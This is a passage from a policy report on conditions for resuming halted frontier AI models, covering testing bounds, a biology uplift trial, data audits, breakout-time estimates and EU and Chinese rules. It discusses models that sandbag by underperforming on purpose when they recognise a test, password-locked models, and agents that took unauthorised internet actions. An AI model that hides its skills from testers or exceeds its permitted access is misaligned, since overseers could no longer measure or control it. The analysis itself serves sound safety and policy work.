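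The bound gives little assurance against a persistent attacker. 1,000 clean trials can't rule out a true rate of 0.3%, and at that rate someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. To show that such an attacker has at most a 1% chance, the tester would have to lower the bound on $p$ to 0.001%, which takes 300,000 clean trials.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the tester's 1,000 prompts are rewordings of 50 questions, and the model responds the same way to every version of a question, there are only 50 independent trials, and the bound is about 6%.

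An adaptive attacker violates a more basic assumption, that the tester's attempts resemble the attacker's. Suppose one wording in a million gets past the safeguards. A tester who tries 1,000 wordings at random will almost certainly miss it, and the 0.3% upper bound on the success rate will be correct for random wordings. But an attacker learns from each refusal instead of choosing at random, so the bound doesn't predict how soon he will find a wording that works. Once he finds one, he can use it every time and post it online.

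### From test scores to laboratory work

Even a perfect measurement of a model's knowledge wouldn't show how much harm that knowledge could cause. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but that score doesn't show how much the model would help a novice in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that expectation with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. One randomly chosen group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025 without safety classifiers.

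Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though this difference was not quite statistically significant. They also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

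As with a test of a model, finding no difference in this trial doesn't prove that there was none. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The upper limit of its estimate is more useful because it suggests that a very large effect is unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The estimate from mid-2025 is well below a fivefold improvement.

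The trial didn't try to measure the worst case. The participants received four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Newer models may help more, especially if they come with better tools or connect to automated laboratory equipment.

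In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without. The two results are compatible, because someone can get good advice about an experiment and still contaminate the cells.

If models with all their biological knowledge barely changed how many novices in the laboratory trial finished, removing that knowledge could not have prevented many from finishing. A large drop on WMDP might therefore have meant only a small drop in risk from novices in 2025. The trial provides little evidence about experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions, or about cyber attacks, where a model can do much of the work itself. A test that requires a working exploit is much closer to the real harm than a multiple-choice question about viruses.

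### Models that underperform on purpose

All these tests assume that the model does its best. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called *sandbagging*. A developer that wanted to pass could train a model to answer hazardous questions badly unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. Researchers have built such *password-locked* models to study whether testers can recover a hidden skill. In principle, a model could also underperform without its developer intending it, if it recognised a test and had learned that high scores lead to restrictions. A model could plausibly recognise a test, since GPT-6 Astra may have noticed that AISI's supply-chain test was a simulation.

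Sandbagging makes the bound of $3/n$ meaningless, because a model that fails on purpose can fail every trial and still have the skill. Expert prompting may not help if the skill is unlocked by a long random password, since nobody is likely to guess it.

Fine-tuning is a better defence against a model that underperforms on purpose, because training on correct answers changes the weights whether or not the model is trying. A hidden skill may then reappear quickly. But the tester needs correct answers to train on, and few people could write them for the most advanced cyber attacks. Reinforcement learning doesn't need them, but it only strengthens behaviour that the model tries, so the tester has nothing to reward if the model never attempts the task.

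Testers can also check whether a model's hazardous skills match its general ability. Wallace and colleagues made a similar comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini. If a resumed model did much worse on hazardous tasks than its general ability would predict, testers would have reason to look more closely. The gap alone wouldn't show whether the developer had removed the skill or the model was concealing it.

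### Auditing the training data

A regulator can avoid the problem of sandbagging by examining the training data instead of the model. For example, METR's template allows a developer to rely on tests that take few resources only if, among other things, it hasn't specially trained the model on chemical or biological data. A resumption condition for a filtered model could go further and let auditors inspect the dataset and the filter.

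The bound of $3/n$ works better here, because the documents are fixed and an auditor can choose them at random. But hazardous documents are rare, so a sample that contains none can still miss many of them. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* left about 375 million documents in the pretraining data. If an auditor read 3,000 of them and found nothing hazardous, the share of hazardous documents could still be 0.1%, or 375,000 documents, about 15 times as many as in WMDP's biology forget set. To rule out a collection the size of the forget set, the auditor would have to read about 46,000 documents. At a minute each, that would take one person more than four months of full-time work.

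Auditors could save time by searching for hazardous material directly, or by mixing their own test documents into the data to see how many the filter catches. These documents need to resemble real web pages, which the artificial ones in Anthropic's experiment apparently didn't. Auditors would also need evidence that the developer trained the model on the dataset it showed them. The developer might record a digital fingerprint of the data before training starts, then let auditors repeat a short part of the run to check that it produces the same weights.

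An audit of the training data can't replace tests of the model. An auditor could have confirmed that OpenAI cut biology data for gpt-oss, but not that the cuts made the model less capable. To measure a filter's effect, an auditor also needs an unfiltered model for comparison, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a developer has used unlearning, the original training data will still contain the hazardous material, so only tests of the model can show whether the unlearning worked.

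## What a resumption rule could rest on

Once a regulator has the test results, it still has to decide what the developer may do next. Letting a model "resume" could mean letting the developer train it further, use it internally, offer it to the public or publish its weights. Evidence that supports allowing one of these may not support allowing another.

### The parts of a rule

A resumption rule has to specify which activity may resume, what evidence is enough, who judges that evidence and what would trigger a new halt. The activities carry different risks:

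- Further training changes the weights, so earlier test results may no longer apply.
- Internal use involves no members of the public, but the model can still cause harm. AISI's agents took unauthorised action on the live internet during a test.
- A public service is open to jailbreaks and misuse, though the developer can monitor it and shut it down.
- Publication of the weights is permanent.

Allowing internal use first makes sense if the danger comes from outsiders. But if the halt concerned a model that acts on its own, internal use may be the riskiest activity, because testers and staff sometimes run the model with its safeguards switched off.

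No number of failed attempts to elicit a capability can prove that it is absent, so the rule must also assign the burden of proof. An inconclusive test would end the halt if the regulator had to show that the model is still dangerous, but prolong it if the developer had to show that the model is safe. PauseAI puts the whole burden on developers, since it would allow training above its limits only with a guarantee of safety, which no existing test can give. A more workable rule would vary the developer's burden according to how easily the regulator could correct a mistake, making it heavy for publishing weights and lighter for a service that the regulator can stop the same day.

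The European Union leaves the judgement mostly to developers. Companies can sign the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to go ahead with developing or releasing a model. They must also report to the AI Office, which oversees these models, before putting a model on the market. PauseAI wants an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to approve large training runs and deployments. Such an agency would need its own testers to avoid relying on what developers told it.

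Permission to resume should lapse when the facts behind it change. Possible triggers include further training, a weaker classifier, a serious bypass of the safeguards, theft of the weights, and the discovery of an easier way to restore a removed capability. A rule that covered only changes to the weights would not have applied when Fable 5's biology classifier was loosened. But if every software update required a new halt, developers would be slow to repair faulty safeguards. For small changes, quickly repeating the main tests would probably be enough.

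### Four candidates

A regulator could choose among four kinds of permission, or combine them:

| Permission | Main way it fails | Whom the regulator must trust | Can the regulator withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model with gated access | A jailbreaker, a dishonest approved user or a thief gets the full capability | The developer, the approved users and every laboratory with an unrestricted copy | Yes, by ordering the developer to switch off the service |
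| Closed model with unlearning | New prompts or further training bring the knowledge back | The developer, which must guard the weights and test again after each change | Yes, in the same way |
| Open weights with filtered data | Someone supplies the missing material by fine-tuning or in a prompt | The developer before publication, and everyone who downloads the model afterwards | No |
| Closed model for approved domains | A disguised request gets through, or the approved domain includes the hazard | The developer, and customers who set an agent's permissions | Yes, for one domain or for all of them |

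Gated access has the best record, because developers have already used it to bring back Fable 5 and to release Astra. It also keeps the full capability available to vaccine researchers and network defenders. But the weights remain as dangerous as they were at the halt, so a rule based on gated access would depend mainly on computer security and user vetting. A regulator would have to inspect both and test the classifiers.

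Unlearning is too weak to justify resumption by itself. It costs little to apply, though, and a regulator might require it for the public version of a closed model, where it would give some protection if a jailbreak got past the classifiers. That protection may not justify the damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects, such as introductory virology.

Limiting a model to approved domains suits a customer with one narrow job. A hospital that wants help with appointment letters doesn't need the model to discuss viruses, but a vaccine company would lose most of what it pays for if the model refused.

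A developer could filter the biology data for a model's successor and also keep its weights closed, serving it behind classifiers. Anyone who jailbroke the successor would reach a model that had never been trained on the material, and anyone who stole the weights would have to retrain it. For biology, this combination looks better than any single option in the table. For cyber skill, filtering took so little away from Kimi K3.1 Pro that preventing misuse would still depend almost entirely on access controls.

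The "yes" answers in the last column have a practical limit. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for everyone when it received the US directive, so a government can get a hosted model withdrawn quickly. But as more hospitals and companies come to depend on a model, withdrawing it does more harm, and a regulator will be more reluctant to order it.

### Breakout time

A regulator could set a minimum for how hard a removed capability must be to restore. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a precedent. Its negotiators aimed to keep Iran's *breakout time*, the time it would need to get a bomb, to at least a year so that other countries could notice and respond.

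A September 2026 proposal for an AI pause applied the idea to AI. It would set the permitted level of AI so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach gravely dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a biological attack. The period includes a large margin for error, so if an estimate of three years turned out to be three times too long, there would still be a year to act.

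Applied to removal, the rule would let a halted model return only if restoring the capability takes longer than catching whoever tries:

$$T_{\text{recovery}} > T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{response}}$$

A lock that takes ten minutes to pick protects a building if a guard passes every five minutes, but it only delays a burglar if no guard ever comes.

Nobody monitors what people do with open weights. Inspectors could count Iran's centrifuges, but someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on rented chips looks like any other customer. If nobody notices an attempt to recover the removed capability, no minimum recovery time is long enough. A minimum cost may be more useful, because it at least rules out attackers who can't afford it.

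Recovery times are also far below a year on current estimates. For a filtered model with a trillion active weights, even the higher estimate, about 220,000 GPU-hours, would take 64 chips almost five months and 1,000 chips nine days. A rule that sets a threshold in days or months therefore also has to specify the attacker's chips, data and skill.

Suppose the rule demanded a full year from an attacker with 1,000 H100s. That is 8.76 million GPU-hours, or about $35 million at $4 an hour. At the speed assumed in the earlier estimates, the chips would perform about $10^{25}$ operations. For comparison, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about $4 \times 10^{24}$. An attacker facing a recovery cost that high might do better to train a new model. The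 real barrier is the cheaper of two routes:

$$C_{\text{breakout}} = \min(C_{\text{recovery}},\ C_{\text{alternative}})$$

Here $C_{\text{alternative}}$ is the cost of getting the same capability some other way, for example from an unfiltered open model. Removal can raise only $C_{\text{recovery}}$, so once a rival publishes an equally capable unfiltered model, the developer can't meet a high threshold however thorough its filter is.

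### Who measures it, and how it decays

Testers measure the recovery cost by attacking the model, and they can only overestimate it, because there may be a cheaper attack they didn't find. Rosati and colleagues changed only the learning rate and broke defences that had seemed to hold. A regulator should therefore require a measured recovery cost several times higher than the one it wants.

Developers have little reason to attack their own models as hard as they can. A government laboratory would be a better tester, as would a contractor paid extra each time it finds a cheaper attack. The tester would also need the material that the developer filtered out. In biology, this means keeping a ready-made collection of hazardous papers, which few organisations should hold.

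Even an accurate figure goes out of date. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cite a historical estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. The estimate concerns training models from scratch, so applying it to recovery is a guess. If it did apply, a recovery cost of $C_0$ at release would fall after $t$ years to

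$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{3^t}$$

A model that cost $880,000 to restore at release would cost about $11,000 four years later, even if chips got no cheaper. For the cost to stay above $1 million for five years, it would have to start at $243 million. Progress can also be sudden. Scher and colleagues mention an estimate that the *transformer*, the design behind current language models, cut computing needs about sevenfold when it arrived.

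A regulator can retest a closed model each year and withdraw permission if its hazardous capabilities become too easy to recover. With open weights, the decision made at release has to remain sound for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

PauseAI would try to slow the decay by limiting the publication of more efficient training methods and perhaps limiting improvements in chips. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would restrict research on AI algorithms and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s could supply the 1,500 GPU-hours in the lower recovery estimate in about four days, although they have too little memory for a model as large as Kimi K3. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, the limit would have to fall below a single H100 within three years to give the same protection.

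AI also differs from uranium in that a capable model can help with AI research, whereas a stock of enriched uranium does nothing to speed up further enrichment. A model that has had its virology knowledge removed but still programs well could help an attacker write the software for retraining it.

Scher and colleagues considered a stricter version of their agreement, in which countries would dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them. A rogue project might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose instead to keep the chips, so that people could go on using existing AI, and to rely on inspection to catch violations early. A regulator that wants both open weights and a long breakout time has neither protection, because the means of recovering hazardous capabilities are widely available and nobody is inspecting their use.

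A recovery threshold makes more sense as a second line of defence for a closed, filtered model. In that case, it measures how much time the authorities would have to respond to a theft of the weights, provided the developer notices it.

### Halts called for other reasons

Removing hazardous capabilities doesn't address every reason for a halt. For example, OpenAI paused in September because of unauthorised internet access. Scher and colleagues want a halt mainly because they fear that future AI systems will pursue their own goals, and they would stop development before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research. A model could pursue its own goals or automate research without knowing any virology.

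Filtering out machine-learning papers would probably leave much of a model's skill at AI research in place, because that skill consists largely of programming, mathematics and running experiments. Filtering out security material likewise left much of the skill at hacking. Many developers would also object to removing AI research skill, because they want their models to help with this work.

Restriction seems more promising. A rule could limit how much computing an AI agent may use for experiments, or forbid it from changing its successor's training without a person's approval. However, the users in this case are the developer's own staff, so classifiers on the public service wouldn't affect them, and an outside inspector would have to see what happens inside the company.

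Removal can still be used where it works, because the conditions for resuming can depend on the reason for the halt. A halt over biological knowledge could end with a successor trained on filtered data, and a halt over unauthorised actions could end with tighter containment and long trials in realistic settings. OpenAI's return to training in October roughly fits this pattern, since the company tightened containment but reported no change to what its models knew.

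The exits can't be completely separate, though. Gated access does little against a model that starts attacks on its own, so if a model fails a test of its behaviour, the rule should suspend any permission that depends on gated access. A failed test matters less for a permission that depends on filtering biology data out of training, because the model still wouldn't have learned the material, although it might look it up if it had a search tool.

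Separate exits also require a complete list of triggers. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so governments should limit all large training runs in advance. If they are right, a model could meet every exit condition on the list and still have a hazard no one tested for.

### What advocates and critics would accept

The Center for AI Safety's case for removal concerns misuse. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, recommended a grant for the research that led to WMDP. On Manifund, a charity funding website, he wrote that removing hazardous capabilities would "greatly help reduce AI x-risk from malicious use and unilateral actors". (X-risk, or existential risk, is the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) He also thought the timing was good because the US government had just asked NIST to help develop standards for dual-use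 models.

This argument fits well with separate exits, since it doesn't include the claim that removal would stop a model from acting on its own. Its method is weaker, because the project set out to develop unlearning techniques, which have held up poorly against attackers.

PauseAI's condition for training applies regardless of what a model knows. It covers general models with more than $10^{12}$ weights, models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, and any that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4. PauseAI would allow this training to resume only after researchers solve the *alignment problem*, which is how to make an AI system reliably do what people intend. They may never solve it, so the pause could be permanent.

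The agreement drafted at MIRI has lower limits. It would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. By the usual rule of thumb, each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$, so researchers could still train such models with approval. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about $5 \times 10^{24}$, five times the upper limit, so the agreement would have prohibited that run even though the company had filtered the model's biology data. The agreement makes exceptions for narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

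Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the limits, including years of success in alignment research, expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. Removing hazardous capabilities could help control misuse, but it does not affect the other conditions.

One advantage of limiting computing over testing for knowledge is that inspectors can count chips and the hours they run, and a model can't distort that count by hiding what it knows. But the limit is crude, because it also stops harmless large models, and a small fine-tuning run that restores a dangerous skill could fall well below it.

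Developers mostly rely on gated access, which is quick to put in place and easy to repair. But a company can rewrite its own rules. Semafor reports that Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. An executive said it made little sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a good argument for rules that bind every developer, and it is close to the reasoning of people who want a much longer halt.

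### Current law and drafts

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to setting a condition for resumption. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*, a developer that finds a risk unacceptable must take corrective action before it continues developing or deploying the model. The law firm lists filtering training data and limiting access as possible measures. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes them as examples that "may be appropriate", so the code doesn't seem to require filtering in every case.

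The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The Commission's powers to demand access to a model or recall it were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall could take a hosted model off the market, but it couldn't retrieve published weights. Under the code, a developer's duty to protect a model's weights from theft ends once it publishes them. Someone who fine-tunes a published model takes on the documentation duties for that modification.

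China's draft export controls deal with hazardous capabilities more directly. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the proposed export ban on malware-generating AI, published on 16 October, covers only technology that meets certain thresholds and could attack critical systems. Exporting tools for discovering vulnerabilities would require a licence. A rule for removing cyber skill would need roughly the same division between attack tools and work shared by attackers and defenders. The draft would also ban exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous by genetic modification or repeated growth in the laboratory.

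Exporters would need a separate licence for the weights of a model that took at least $10^{26}$ operations to train, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that by 20 October no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold, but four had passed the size threshold. Developers could avoid the size threshold by making a model slightly smaller. The top-ten test is harder to avoid but vague, since organisations rank models differently.

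The draft also has a provision that resembles a legal standard for data filtering. A model trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category of sensitive information, would need a licence. JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that a developer could avoid this requirement if such data made up no more than 0.1% of the data it used. The developer would also have to show, among other things, that the important data hadn't substantially improved the model's ability to help develop core technologies in the field concerned.

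A similar allowance for hazardous biology would be far too generous. In the protein study by Maiwald and colleagues, the families of viruses that infect humans made up only about 0.1% of the training data, so a developer could have kept nearly all of that data. The requirement about the data's effect is a better model for a resumption rule, because a model can learn a great deal from a small amount of text.

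The draft was not yet law when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) appeared on 3 December. For now, companies that export the listed technologies only have to register with the commerce ministry before exporting, as they have since the day the draft came out.

China's proposed export controls would not cover technology that is already public, including through open-source release. The ministry also promises automatic licences for exports that involve open-source development, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Moonshot published the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, during the consultation, though there is no evidence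 that the draft affected its timing. A resumption rule with the same exemption would be most lenient towards open-source release, which is the only form of release that a regulator cannot withdraw.
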